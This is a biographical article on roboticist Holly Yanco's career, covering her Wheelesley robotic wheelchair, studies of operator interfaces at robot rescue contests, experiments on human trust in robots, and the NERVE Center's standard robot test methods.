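# Holly Yanco's career in robotics, from MIT to UMass Lowell and UMass Amherst

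## Education and the robotic wheelchair, 1991 to 2001

Holly Yanco is an American computer scientist who works on human-robot interaction and methods for testing robots. She began teaching at the University of Massachusetts Lowell in 2001 and moved to the University of Massachusetts Amherst in September 2025. According to her UMass Amherst faculty page, she now holds distinguished professorships in mechanical and industrial engineering and in computer science.

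Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study of how people and robots work together. It covers how a person controls a robot, what the robot's displays show, how much people trust the robot and whether they are safe around it. In an interview for *Why This Robotics Pioneer is Sticking With Academia* (Heater, 2025), Yanco defined the field broadly, to include bystanders as well as operators and any work that makes a robot easier to understand.

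In shared control, a person gives the high-level commands and the machine handles the low-level steering. A wheelchair rider might choose "forward" at the start of a corridor, and the chair would avoid the walls until the rider chose something else. Designers divide the work in different ways. On the chair in Robohub's *shared control for wheelchairs*, the rider steers with a joystick while a computer generates its own command to move the chair away from obstacles and towards a goal. The chair follows a weighted mixture of the two commands, with weights that depend on how well the person and the machine are each performing. Yanco's chair, an earlier design, kept high-level commands and low-level steering separate.

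### Wellesley and MIT

Yanco studied computer science and philosophy at Wellesley College, a women's college near Boston, according to Aguirre's *Robotics Expert Earns Top Faculty Honor* (2015). Her Wikipedia biography, *Holly Yanco*, dates her graduation to 1991. She then went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for both her graduate degrees.

Her master's thesis, *Robot communication* (1994), grew out of work with her adviser, Lynn Andrea Stein, on getting robots to develop a common language without a programmer fixing the meanings in advance. Yanco gave two robots, Ernie and Bert, a task that they could do only by communicating. One led, and the other had to copy its actions. They had a small vocabulary, and over time they developed meanings for it that improved their performance. UMass Lowell's *Holly Yanco's Publications* lists five shorter papers on the subject between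 1992 and 1994, one of them written with Stein.

Yanco changed both adviser and subject for her doctorate. Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist, supervised her dissertation, *Shared user-computer control of a robotic wheelchair system* (2000). She now studied communication between a disabled person and their wheelchair.

### How Wheelesley worked

The wheelchair was called Wheelesley, after Wellesley College, where the project began. The KISS Institute for Practical Robotics built it for Yanco as a successor to two earlier chairs named Tin Man. The institute's *TinMan* explains that the controllers in this series sit between a power wheelchair's input device and its ordinary motor controller, so they can adjust a command before it reaches the motors. Tin Man I added only a few hundred dollars' worth of equipment to a stock chair. Yanco and her students at Wellesley wrote Wheelesley's navigation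 software and graphical interface. They showed the chair at the robot exhibition of the 1995 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, where it tied for first place in a wheelchair limbo contest.

Yanco intended the chair for people who cannot drive a powered wheelchair with a standard joystick. Her 2002 paper *Evaluating the Performance of Assistive Robotic Systems* includes in this group people with cerebral palsy, quadriplegics, and stroke patients who fail to notice things on one side. Some can move a joystick but cannot make fine corrections. Others can only press a switch with the head or another part of the body, and some cannot use any existing device and depend on a caregiver to push them.

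Disabled users differ most in their access method, the device they use to control a wheelchair or computer. It may be a joystick, a head switch or a sip-and-puff tube, which responds to the user's breath. Yanco therefore built the user interface as a separate, adaptable part of her robotic wheelchair.

1. The rider chose a direction (forward, left, right or back) or a stop on a screen, using whichever access method suited them.
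2. Infrared sensors detected objects close to the chair, and sonar sensors measured distance by timing the echo of a sound pulse.
3. The software steered from those readings as they came in. It corrected the chair's drift and guided it around obstacles while keeping to the direction the rider had chosen.
4. The chair carried on in this way until the rider stopped it or gave a new command.

The chair had no map and responded only to what its sensors detected at that moment. This approach, called reactive control, is the part of the design that owes most to Brooks. In the 1980s he had argued that a mobile robot can act without a detailed internal model of its surroundings, and that simple behaviours linked closely to its sensors can guide it through a cluttered room. Because the wheelchair worked this way, the rider could take it into an unfamiliar building without anyone surveying the place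 first.

A purely reactive chair has no map and cannot plan a route, so Yanco's design left that job to the rider. The rider is also the only one who knows where they want to go, and may change their mind halfway down a corridor. *CoNav Chair* (2025) compares manual, autonomous and shared control of a powered wheelchair in a constrained indoor environment, and reports that shared control was more usable than either alternative on combined measures of efficiency, safety and ease of use. That result supports the division of labour Yanco chose some three decades earlier.

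Yanco worked with James Gips, a computer scientist at Boston College, on two adaptations of the interface. Gips had developed EagleEyes, which lets a person move a cursor by looking. Electrodes on the face detect the small voltage changes that accompany eye movements. In 1997 Yanco and Gips published a preliminary investigation of steering the wheelchair through electrodes. They then worked on single-switch scanning, in which commands light up in turn and the user presses a single switch when the wanted command is lit.

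Yanco calls single-switch scanning the access method of last resort for powered wheelchairs, mainly because of drift. A joystick user can easily correct a chair that veers slightly to the left, but a person with one switch has to stop the chair, wait for the right-hand arrow to light, press the switch, stop the turn, wait for the forward arrow and press again. They may have to do this several times in a long corridor. A chair that could keep itself straight would remove most of that work, and the next experiment measured the reduction.

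### The 1998 experiment

Yanco and Gips presented the results in June 1998 at the annual conference of RESNA, the North American society for rehabilitation engineering, and Yanco gave a longer account of the experiment in 2002. They tested 14 able-bodied people, seven men and seven women aged 18 to 43. All were familiar with computers, and none had driven the chair before.

Each person drove the chair under robotic control, in which it used its sensors to correct drift and avoid obstacles, and under manual control, in which it carried out commands without that help. Both modes used the same screen and single switch. Yanco explains that comparing a joystick chair with a robotic chair that used scanning would have changed both the access method and the steering, making it impossible to tell which caused the difference.

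Subjects first practised with the motors off, then spent about two minutes on each mode away from the test course. The course was 20 metres long and had turns in both directions. Its obstacles were couches, chairs, a table, a trash can and a fire extinguisher hung 30 centimetres above the floor. The people in the offices along the hallway left three doors open or closed as they chose. Each run went up the course and back, excluding the turn in the middle. Each subject made four runs, alternating between the modes, and half the subjects began with each mode. The computer recorded clicks and times, and a researcher counted scrapes, including touches of the bumper.

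Averaging the two runs in each mode from Yanco's figures gives the following.

| Average per run | Manual control | Robotic control | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 83.7 | 23.8 | 59.9 |
| Scanning time (seconds) | 87.4 | 28.1 | 59.3 |
| Moving time (seconds) | 314.1 | 272.7 | 41.4 |
| Total time (seconds) | 401.4 | 300.7 | 100.7 |

Robotic control saved about 60 clicks (71%) and about 101 seconds (25%). On all four measures, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was below one in ten thousand. About 59 of the saved seconds were scanning time, when the driver was waiting for the correct arrow to light. The other 41 or so were driving time. The chair's speed was constant, so driving time presumably fell because the chair took a straighter path with fewer corrective turns.

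The scanning figure depends on how fast the arrows change. Yanco assumed that half of all clicks were for forward and a quarter for each turn, with one second per arrow and half a second to react. If forward lights first and the turns follow, the average wait is 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.75 seconds, and adding the reaction time makes the average time per click 1.25 seconds. Her subjects were slightly faster, at about 1.0 seconds per click in manual mode and 1.2 in robotic mode. Under the same assumptions, a driver who needed two seconds per arrow would take about 2 seconds per click, so 60 fewer clicks would save two minutes. People with severe impairments may well need the slower setting, so the benefit to them could be larger than the experiment showed.

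Practice accounted for little of the gap between manual and robotic control. Subjects used significantly fewer clicks on their second run in each mode, so experienced drivers might have less use for the robot. Yanco tested this by driving the course manually ten times herself. Over the last five runs she averaged 68 clicks, still almost three times the average for novices under robotic control. She was only one driver, and she had designed the system, but her average is a reasonable estimate of the best that manual driving could achieve.

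On a scale of 1 to 10, the subjects rated robotic control 8.7 on average and manual control 3.5, and none of them preferred manual control.

The experiment showed much less about safety. Subjects averaged 0.25 scrapes per run under manual control and 0.18 under robotic control, or seven scrapes and five over 28 runs in each mode. The difference was not statistically significant. Nobody hit anything hard in either mode, and twelve light contacts are too few to show whether the sensors made the chair safer.

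Other groups' trials, which Yanco reviewed in 2002, suggest that the time saving came largely from the slow access method. Four able-bodied people drove the VAHM chair with single-switch scanning, and assistance cut their driving time by 2.5% when each command was lit for 0.8 seconds and by 13% when it was lit for 4.5 seconds. Drivers of Tin Man II, who used a joystick and buttons, took slightly longer with assistance but made fewer joystick movements. Six people steering NavChair by voice were also slower with assistance, because the chair slowed down near obstacles, but it prevented the occasional collisions they had without it. The courses and chairs differed too much to rank the systems, but steering assistance appears to save time mainly when each correction takes the driver a lot of time or effort, as it did for the people Yanco had in mind.

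None of those people took part in the 1998 experiment, which is its largest limitation. Yanco argued that a chair should be shown to be safe and reliable with able-bodied riders first, because many intended users cannot speak and a researcher may be unable to tell whether they feel comfortable. She wanted physical therapists involved from the early stages, and she thought trials with disabled users should follow one or two people over a long period instead of timing them on a course. Her caution was sound, but the experiment doesn't show whether someone with cerebral palsy would save the same 60 clicks. Robohub reports a later trial in a rehabilitation hospital in which 30 people with various cognitive and physical disabilities all completed a navigation task under shared control. Able-bodied trials remain common, though, and none of the 21 participants in *CoNav Chair* had an impairment.

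The result also depends on how the chair's controls worked and how much the chair drifted. Commands stayed on until the driver cancelled them, so under robotic control a single click could carry the chair the length of a corridor. The number of clicks could be different on a chair that moves only while the driver holds the switch down. A chair that ran straighter by itself would also have given the robot less to correct.

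### Outdoor driving and the thesis

The system that Yanco tested in 1998 worked indoors, where infrared and sonar sensors can detect walls and furniture. The edge of a pavement is much harder for them to detect. In a conference abstract of the same year, *Development of Outdoor Navigation for a Robotic Wheelchair System*, she described a vision system for driving outside and a method for the chair to choose automatically between its indoor and outdoor modes. She considered both necessary for a complete system, because a rider should not have to reconfigure the chair when leaving a building.

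Yanco did the outdoor work in the last stage of her doctorate, which she completed in September 2000. In 2001 she published a separate RESNA paper on developing and testing the outdoor system, and when she cited her thesis in 2002, she described Wheelesley as a system for indoor and outdoor use. That year she still used the indoor trial to illustrate how researchers should evaluate assistive robots. The Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation funded the research.

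### Teaching before 2001

Yanco taught during much of this period. UMass Amherst's *Riccio College of Engineering Welcomes 11 New Faculty Members* (2025) lists Wellesley College, Boston College and ArsDigita University among her earlier employers. She was at Wellesley by 1995, when she and her students exhibited the wheelchair. Gips worked at Boston College, but the years Yanco taught there are uncertain. ArsDigita University was a tuition-free school in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that taught an undergraduate computer science curriculum in one year. It ran only from 2000 to 2001, so she worked there around the end of her doctorate. She started at UMass Lowell in July 2001.

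## The UMass Lowell lab, its students and her faculty posts

Yanco spent 24 years on the computer science faculty at UMass Lowell. She founded the Human-Robot Interaction Lab, whose members range from first-year undergraduates to doctoral candidates, according to *Holly Yanco Named AAAS Fellow* (2024), a notice from the research institute AI-CARING. UMass Lowell's *Distinguished University Professor Award Lauds Exemplary Teaching, Service* (2015) credits her with founding the university's Robotics Lab, apparently the same group under another name.

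### Faculty posts

UMass Lowell's announcements about Yanco do not give the years she received tenure or her promotions. In September 2015 the university named her Distinguished University Professor, its highest faculty distinction, for her teaching, research and service. By then she had won more than $7 million in outside grants and written more than 120 research papers, Aguirre reports. The appointment ran until August 2018 and included a public lecture. She still used the title on slides she made in 2021 or later.

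In 2022 UMass Lowell launched the Richard A. Miner School of Computer and Information Sciences. Yanco became its first head and still led it in April 2024, according to UMass Lowell's *Honor Recognizes Professor Holly Yanco's Contributions to Computer Science* (2024).

### Watching operators at rescue competitions

Yanco had tested her own machine in the wheelchair experiment, but in her early years at Lowell she studied other people's robots and the mistakes their operators made. She worked with Jill Drury of the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, and Jean Scholtz of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops test methods for robots. From 2002 they observed teams at the annual robot rescue competition of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They chose urban search and rescue because it is safety-critical,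 as they explain in *Applying CSCW and HCI Techniques to Human-Robot Interaction* (2004).

The teams competed with response robots, which are used in emergencies, for example to search a collapsed building. NIST had designed the arena. Its yellow section resembled a slightly damaged office, its orange section had stairs, ramps and holes in an upper floor, and its red section was rubble, with layers that gave way under a heavy robot. The victims were mannequins, some with heating pads, moving fingers or recordings of people calling for help. The operator sat at a remote station and could not see the robot, so finding victims without hitting them depended on situation awareness, the operator's grasp of where the robot is, what surrounds it and what it is doing.

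The researchers could not affect the result of a contest, so they watched in silence. They filmed the operator's screen with one camera and followed the robot with another. After each run they briefly interviewed the operator, and they later used the judges' score sheets to mark every critical incident on a hand-drawn map of the robot's path. In *Evaluation of Human-Robot Interaction Awareness in Search and Rescue* (2004), Scholtz, Young and colleagues define a critical incident as a situation in which the robot could damage itself, the victim or its surroundings.

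The group coded every second of the 2002 contest runs, recording how long operators spent navigating, finding victims, dealing with failures and handling the robots. *Beyond Usability Evaluation* (2004), by Yanco, Drury and Scholtz, used four systems from that contest as its case study. The moments when something went wrong proved the most useful, so from 2003 the researchers coded only these critical incidents. They linked each one to something the operator had failed to notice about the robot's status, location or activities.

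In 2002, one operator drove for several minutes with the camera pointing off-centre because nothing on the screen showed its angle. His team added indicators for the camera's position the following year. The researchers also saw more rear collisions with robots that had no rear-facing camera.

### The 2007 study

Yanco and Drury, in *Rescuing Interfaces* (2007), compared the finalists from three years of the AAAI contest. Four of eight teams reached the final rounds in 2002, four of six in 2003 and five of seven in 2004, which gave 13 entries from nine different teams. Each entry made between three and six runs of up to 20 minutes. The official scoring changed from year to year, so Yanco and Drury used a simpler formula:

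Performance score = victims found − (0.25 × minor penalties) − (1 × major penalties)

Judges gave a minor penalty for bumping a victim or damaging the arena, and a major one for something like collapsing a layer of rubble.

Only one team, labeled Team C in the study, reached the finals in all three years. It kept the same robots but changed its interface each time.

| Year | Main interface | Victims per run | Minor penalties per run | Major penalties per run | Average score |
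|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Text-based, with 14 text windows | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| 2003 | Six graphical windows, keyboard control | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 2004 | One full-screen window, joystick control | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

Most of Team C's improvement came from fewer penalties. Team B, which also kept its robot, improved from −1.8 in 2002 to 2.2 in 2003, after it finished its mapping software and moved the video onto its main screen. These cases suggest that a simpler display helps, but neither team changed only its display. Team C also switched to a joystick and relied less on autonomy, and both teams had more experience by their later contests.

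Yanco and Drury advised designers to use a single monitor, give the video plenty of space and keep windows from overlapping. They suggested using a second robot, if available, to look at a stuck one. They also recommended designing for the intended user instead of the developer, who might be the only person able to remember ten or more keyboard commands.

The evidence for using a single monitor is weaker than the contest rankings suggest. Every team that came first or second used one, apart from the 2002 winner, but the rankings also depended on factors such as map quality and the number of operators. On Yanco and Drury's score, the seven entries with a single monitor averaged 1.6 and the six with several monitors averaged about 1.4. Without Team B's unfinished 2002 system, the average for several monitors rises to 2.1. Team E, which had four monitors and three operators, scored highest in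 2003. Yanco and Drury also found no strong correlation between the size of a team's video window and its performance in a given year.

The developers operated their own systems, so the contests tested the interfaces under favourable conditions. A visiting fire chief once tried two of the systems, but the researchers could not ask the teams to compete with rescue workers at the controls.

The lab then designed its own interfaces. Yanco wrote a paper with Michael Baker, Robert Casey and Brenden Keyes in 2004 about improved interfaces for search and rescue. All three had helped collect data for the competition study. Papers about where to place a robot's cameras and successive versions of a search interface followed in 2006 and 2007.

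### Students and other members of the lab

Munjal Desai completed his doctorate at UMass Lowell in 2012 with a thesis on modelling trust to improve human-robot interaction. He was at Google by 2014. Four other researchers published with Yanco on several of the lab's main subjects, but joint papers do not show whether she supervised their doctorates.

Katherine Tsui worked with Yanco on controls for a wheelchair-mounted robotic arm, a subject close to that of Yanco's doctorate. By December 2024 Tsui was a manager in the Large Behavior Models division of the Toyota Research Institute, according to Fretwell (2024), and was on the committee for a UMass Lowell doctorate about trust between people and robots.

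Mark Micire worked on controlling robots through large touchscreens. In a 2009 study, he, Yanco and three colleagues asked 31 people to show how they would naturally command a team of robots in 26 tasks. Yanco summarises the results in *Designing Robots for Humans*. The researchers coded 3,197 gestures. Taps made up half of those for selecting something, and drags with one or more fingers made up 84% of those for positioning it. Every participant used a two-handed gesture at least once. The group wanted controls that emergency staff could learn quickly, and the results indicated which gestures people would already expect to work.

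Daniel Brooks was the lead author of a 2020 chapter on how robots and people should communicate when a robot fails. Zhao Han co-wrote a 2021 paper on design guidelines for assistive robot arms.

### Desai's experiments on trust

Yanco and Drury had found in earlier tests that people lost situation awareness after a robot had been driving itself for a long time. But an operator who never lets the robot drive gains nothing from its autonomy. The sensible course is to let the robot drive while it is reliable and take over when it starts to fail. Desai studied how trust affects the operator's choice and how failures change trust while a person is operating the robot. His work was part of a project Yanco ran with Aaron Steinfeld of Carnegie Mellon University.

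Yanco, Desai, Drury and Steinfeld describe the method in a chapter of Mittu, Sofge and colleagues' *Robust Intelligence and Trust in Autonomous Systems* (2016). Participants drove a real robot remotely through a slalom course of boxes labeled with the direction to take. They could let the robot drive itself or share control in a robot-assisted mode, steering with a gamepad while the robot helped. They also had to find four simulated victims, avoid obstacles and finish quickly.

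The researchers told participants that the robot found its way by reading barcodes on the boxes and might misread some of them. The robot actually followed a route they had programmed in advance, so they could decide exactly when it went wrong. Participants could earn up to $30, depending on their performance and speed. They lost 20 points out of 100 for passing a box on the wrong side, even if the robot was driving, which gave them a reason to watch it.

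Each participant made five runs. The robot was reliable throughout the first run. The order of the other four varied. The robot was reliable throughout one of them, and in the other three it became unreliable early, in the middle or late. Each unreliable period lasted about a third of the course.

Earlier studies had usually measured trust with a questionnaire after the run. Desai's group kept the questionnaires but also asked participants every 25 seconds whether their trust had increased, decreased or stayed the same. The researchers plotted the answers over time and used the area under the curve to measure trust during the run. Twelve people took part in the basic experiment, and another 16 drove with an indicator of the robot's confidence on the screen.

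Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) found in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* that early failures reduced trust in a way that questionnaires after the run did not detect. Trust was also slow to change and did not simply rise and fall with the robot's current reliability.

Part of the effect of early failures may come from the measure. Suppose two people each lose one step of trust during a 20-question run and never regain it. If one loses it at the fifth question and the other at the fifteenth, the first person's curve is lower for 15 intervals and the second's for only five. The first person loses three times as much area under the curve, although both finish with the same level of trust. The area is a reasonable measure of trust over a whole run, but a smaller area after an early failure does not prove that the failure did more damage.

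The confidence indicator helped people choose between the two modes. They made fewer wrong turns, hit fewer things and finished sooner, but they switched modes more often and had a higher workload. Their trust was no higher, which the chapter suggests was because the indicator could show that confidence had fallen but not why. Yanco concluded that a robot should give such feedback only when it is failing. However, the average age was 37 in the basic experiment and 22 in the feedback experiment, so age may account for some of the difference.

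The team's report to the National Science Foundation, reproduced on Grantome, states instead that feedback can improve trust. The 2013 paper and the later chapter are more detailed, and both distinguish the effect on people's choice of mode from any effect on trust.

Other experiments in the project also showed that trust is a poor guide to how well someone is using a robot. When Desai changed the interface to reduce situation awareness, participants took longer and rated the robot's performance lower, yet they trusted it more and relied more on full autonomy. In a first study, *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) found that people's trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance.

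In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes* (2012), Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues reanalysed that study to see whether a robot could detect a loss of trust without asking the user. Participants had heard a warning after each wrong turn, but only 39 of their 400 mode switches followed a warning. Among people who switched after a warning, those who had heard more warnings beforehand trusted the robot less (a correlation of −0.40) but spent more of the run in full autonomy (0.42). Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that these people could no longer tell the robot's mistakes from their own and settled for the easier mode.

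Later experiments by other groups also found that trust responds to individual failures. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), trust fell sharply when a robot failed at a construction-style task and rose quickly when it succeeded. Violette and colleagues (2026) found in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* that a success straight after a failure raised perceived reliability as much as any other success. This suggests less inertia than Desai's results did, but perceived reliability is only one part of trust.

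By the time of its report to the National Science Foundation, the project had produced 19 papers. At UMass Lowell it had involved one completed doctorate, two more in progress, two master's degrees, 13 undergraduates and a high-school student.

### Teaching projects

Yanco's first large teaching project at Lowell was Pyro, a Python-based programming environment for robotics courses. She developed it with Douglas Blank, Deepak Kumar and Lisa Meeden to make sophisticated robots accessible to students, and they published on it between 2004 and 2006.

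Yanco established Artbotics, a programme that combined art and robotics in a curriculum for high-school and college students. She worked on it with Fred Martin, Hyun Ju Kim, Linda Silka, Diana Coluntino and others. In 2007 they published papers presenting it as a way to broaden participation in computing and involve the local community in teaching.

In 2010 Yanco helped develop UMass Lowell's minor in robotics. The university's 2024 announcement credits her with creating the curriculum, but both of its 2015 announcements describe the minor as joint work. She also directed the student team that won a NASA contest in 2013 with a robot modelled on a Mars rover.

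### AI-CARING

Yanco returned to assistive technology on a larger scale with AI-CARING, the AI Institute for Collaborative Assistance and Responsive Interaction for Networked Groups. The National Science Foundation funds the institute, which develops AI to help older adults live independently at home. The systems are meant to adapt to each person and work with others involved in their care. In April 2024, Yanco was one of the institute's leaders and head of the Miner School.

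Her UMass Lowell colleague Paul Robinette, an electrical and computer engineer, studies trust calibration for the institute. According to AI-CARING's *Paul Robinette*, the goal is for people to match their use of smart assistants to what the assistants can do.

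## Founding and running the NERVE Center

NIST tried out prototypes of its test courses at robot competitions like the ones Yanco watched. In 2005, in partnership with the US Department of Homeland Security, it began developing a full set of standard test methods for response robots. Each method has a fixed apparatus and procedure, so people can compare different robots, or one robot at different times. Emergency services needed such comparisons because they found it hard to see past manufacturers' marketing, according to NIST's *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots*.

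Before 2013, robotics companies and universities in New England had no such courses nearby and had to take their robots to Maryland or Texas, Yanco explained in UMass Lowell's *New MassTLC Report* (2013). NIST is in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and the Southwest Research Institute in San Antonio had opened its test site in 2010. A company was unlikely to make that trip after every change to a prototype. Massachusetts had more than 150 robotics firms, and Yanco argued that a site within an hour's drive of many of them would let them test more often and shorten their design cycles.

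Companies also wanted repeatable test conditions. Harvest Automation, whose robots worked outdoors on farms and in plant nurseries, had been imitating rain with sprinklers and hoses. In Aguirre's *Brand-New Facility Will Help Spur Robotics R&D* (2013), co-founder Charles Grinnell says that a rain area built to NIST's standards would give the company the same conditions each time.

### How the centre began

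Yanco had often worked with NIST to design robot tests, and her Human-Robot Interaction Lab did much of its early testing in the hallways of Olsen Hall, a university building. Julie Chen, then vice provost for research and later chancellor, approached her about expanding this work into a full testing centre. The New England Robotics Validation and Experimentation (NERVE) Center opened at 1001 Pawtucket Boulevard in Lowell on 12 February 2013.

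Profiles of Yanco name her as the centre's founder, and she directed it from the start. She credits Chen with the idea, saying in Coupal's *Center's Interdisciplinary Research Leads to More Than $25M in Funding* (2023), "Julie had a vision to bring this to UMass Lowell." The two accounts are compatible, since Chen proposed a centre and Yanco already had the testing experience and NIST connection it needed.

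Adam Norton managed the centre. He had joined Yanco's Artbotics programme soon after high school, worked in her lab as a student and earned a fine arts degree in 2010. In January 2013 Ann Virts of NIST travelled to Lowell to calibrate the equipment and train the people who would run the tests.

The first building had 9,000 square feet and a dozen test courses, which NIST and the US Army had helped develop. Robots could climb stairs and ramps, cross sand and gravel, drive through deep water and search a simulated collapsed building. Companies could book a single session or come regularly, and the university promised to keep their results confidential. iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, was the first member.

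### How a standard test works

According to NIST's *Ground Robot Tests*, a standard test method consists of an apparatus, a procedure, a metric and a fault condition. The apparatus represents a task and should be cheap enough for other sites to copy. The method measures what a robot can do without prescribing its design.

The Sustain Speed test is one of the simplest. It is set out on a single form in *Maneuvering and Mobility Tests* (2021) by ASTM International, the standards organisation that publishes NIST's methods for response robots. At full size, the apparatus is a 24-metre line on the ground with an obstacle three metres beyond each end. The robot drives forward with the line between its wheels or tracks, goes around the far obstacle, returns along the line and rounds the other obstacle to complete a 60-metre lap. The operator works from a remote station and relies on the robot's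 cameras and controls.

A completed lap scores one point. A lap scores nothing if the line becomes visible beside the robot, if anyone touches the robot or helps the operator, or if the robot knocks the apparatus so that someone has to reset it. The clock keeps running after a fault. When the time is up, the test administrator records the score, the distance covered in successful laps, the average speed and the percentage of attempts that succeeded. For example, a robot that attempts 20 laps in 20 minutes and faults on one has a score of 19, a successful distance of 1,140 metres, an average speed of 57 metres per minute and a reliability of 95%.

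NIST usually aims to show 80% reliability with 80% confidence. A robot meets that standard if it completes ten repetitions without a fault. If it has a fault, it must go on to 20 repetitions with no more than one fault, or 30 with no more than three.

The repetitions matter because a weak robot can easily succeed once. If the trials are independent, a robot with an 80% chance of success on each one has only about an 11% chance of passing ten in a row. The extra trials give it more chances to pass, but they also let a good robot recover from one unlucky fault. The following figures come from applying NIST's rule to robots of different reliability.

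| True chance of success on each trial | Chance of no faults in the first ten | Chance of passing at 10, 20 or 30 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 20% |
| 90% | 35% | 70% |
| 95% | 60% | 95% |

A robot that is only 80% reliable fails the whole procedure about four times in five, which is where the 80% confidence comes from. A robot needs to be well over 80% reliable to be likely to pass.

Real trials are not fully independent, since a loose track may come off again and a driver may improve with practice, so the record of each fault can be as useful as the score. NIST's guide gives an invented example of a robot that passes a stair course by completing 27 of 30 climbs. Its right track comes off once, it flips over once and its camera falls off once, which gives its designers three faults to fix.

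The developer chooses an expert operator for these tests, so the results show the best performance a buyer could hope for. The rescue contests that Yanco and Drury studied had the same limitation. To address it, NIST has other operators repeat the tests and expresses their scores as a percentage of the expert's. Developers may withhold a bad result, but the published form then shows that they abstained. NIST advises buyers to treat an abstention as a failure if the task is critical to them.

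### From rovers to humanoids and drones

UMass Lowell students used the centre to prepare for NASA's 2013 Robo-Ops contest, in which university teams built planetary rovers. They tested their rover on an 8-by-24-foot sand course. Aguirre (2013) reports that it weighed 76 pounds and cost about $8,500, and that 20 students contributed to it through an undergraduate class. During the contest, the rover ran at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston while its driver sat in the NERVE Center, watching video over a commercial 4G connection.

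The team won in its first year, ahead of the University of Maryland and Worcester Polytechnic Institute, which had won the previous two contests. Norton later said the victory showed the power of a dedicated test facility. The sand course and remote-driving practice probably helped, but one win is weak evidence for that claim. According to UMass Lowell, the judges also gave credit for a publicity campaign.

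NASA then lent Northeastern University and UMass Lowell a much more complicated machine, the humanoid robot Valkyrie. It stands 6 feet 2 inches tall, weighs about 300 pounds and has 44 independently moving joints. It was one of only four in the world. The two universities won the two-year loan in a competition, along with up to $250,000 a year, as Aguirre explains in *'Valkyrie' to Undergo Testing at the University's NERVE Center* (2016). The robot reached Lowell on 6 April 2016, according to Modoono's *Valkyrie has landed* (2016).

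Every robot the centre had tested before Valkyrie moved on wheels or tracks. Valkyrie could use all the courses except those with water. Taskin Padir and Robert Platt of Northeastern concentrated on its balance, movement and grasp, while Yanco studied how it should communicate with people. The robot could not speak and had no facial expressions, so one of her students ran an online survey to learn which icons people would recognise as a request for help. Brennen (2016) reports that in September 2016 the team was still adjusting the balance software and the robot sometimes fell. Yanco's group also helped NASA design courses for a 2017 contest in which teams controlled a virtual Valkyrie.

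The Department of Energy awarded a three-year grant of $1,532,850 for a project in which UMass Lowell would assess whether the Valkyrie robot's hands could replace human hands in gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which nuclear workers handle dangerous material.

The centre also began testing away from Lowell when the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, asked it to help test quadcopters on Cape Cod and in Florida. The staff developed a mobile version of their operations for the work. The flights were evidently part of DARPA's Fast Lightweight Autonomy programme, managed by Mark Micire (DARPA, 2016), who had earlier worked with Yanco on touchscreen controls. The first flights were in a former aircraft hangar on Cape Cod. In Florida, three research teams spent four days flying drones through woodland and around obstacles without GPS or human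 help, according to DARPA's *Smart Quadcopters Find their Way without Human Help or GPS* (2017).

In 2017 the NERVE Center moved to 110 Canal Street in downtown Lowell. The university gave its area as 10,000 square feet both shortly before the move and in 2023, so the center gained different facilities rather than more space. The new building had indoor areas for drones, a set of industrial robot arms called ARMada, and laboratories for measuring human movement. Yanco's group had been working with the Army on tests for exoskeletons, wearable frames that support the body, since at least January 2016. The movement laboratories let physical therapists and exercise scientists take a larger part in that work.

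The Army also paid for a set of tests for small drones that fly indoors and underground. *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (Norton, Ahmadzadeh and colleagues, including Yanco, 2022) describes procedures for everything from battery life to mapping. In one, the operator moves the controls behind more and more walls or floors until the connection fails. In another, a camera films two synchronised stopwatches, one directly and one through the drone's video, to measure the delay. The sample results show why both tests are needed. One drone still sent video through three concrete floors, but it arrived 2.5 seconds late, which could make the drone very hard to fly safely.

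The handbook also has tests for trust and situation awareness, subjects Yanco had studied for years in her own lab. According to *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (2022), the team ran more than 230 tests on eight drones and named the best performer in each applicable category.

### Shared benchmarks for robot hands

In 2024 Yanco won a National Science Foundation grant of nearly $1.5 million for COMPARE (Collaborative Open-source Manipulation Performance Assessment for Robotics Enhancement), a project on robot manipulation, the ability to grasp and handle objects.

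The COMPARE project addresses what Norton calls the "full system problem", Coupal reports. A researcher may have a better method for recognising a block on a table, but they also need an arm, a gripper and the software to run them before they can test it. Because laboratories build these parts differently, one group often cannot use another's published code or tell whether its own results are better. COMPARE is meant to set common guidelines so that researchers can exchange parts and compare results.

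Yanco and Norton prepared for the project with an earlier grant of nearly $300,000, which paid for workshops where researchers said what they wanted from a shared system. Their partners are at Rutgers, Yale, the University of South Florida and Worcester Polytechnic Institute. The project depends on other laboratories choosing to adopt its guidelines, so the number that do will be the best measure of its success.

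### Evidence of the centre's effect

By its tenth anniversary in 2023, the NERVE Center had brought in more than $25 million in funding, according to UMass Lowell's *Acclaimed Robotics Testing Facility Marks Anniversary* (2023). The university also reported that the centre involved 16 faculty members, 10 staff and more than 75 students, and had over 30 robots of its own. The centre had grown well beyond Yanco, Norton and the handful of students who started it, but these figures don't measure whether its tests led to better robots.

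There is good evidence that testing can improve robots. When NIST developed a test in which people threw small robots over a 2.4-metre wall, several developers changed their robots' wheels or materials to survive repeated landings, and the robots they finally delivered were more reliable. NIST also reports that buyers have used its ground-robot tests to specify purchases worth more than $60 million. However, these results come from NIST's programme as a whole, and the NERVE Center's contribution to them is unknown. Because the Center promises confidentiality, its effect on individual companies is especially hard to trace.

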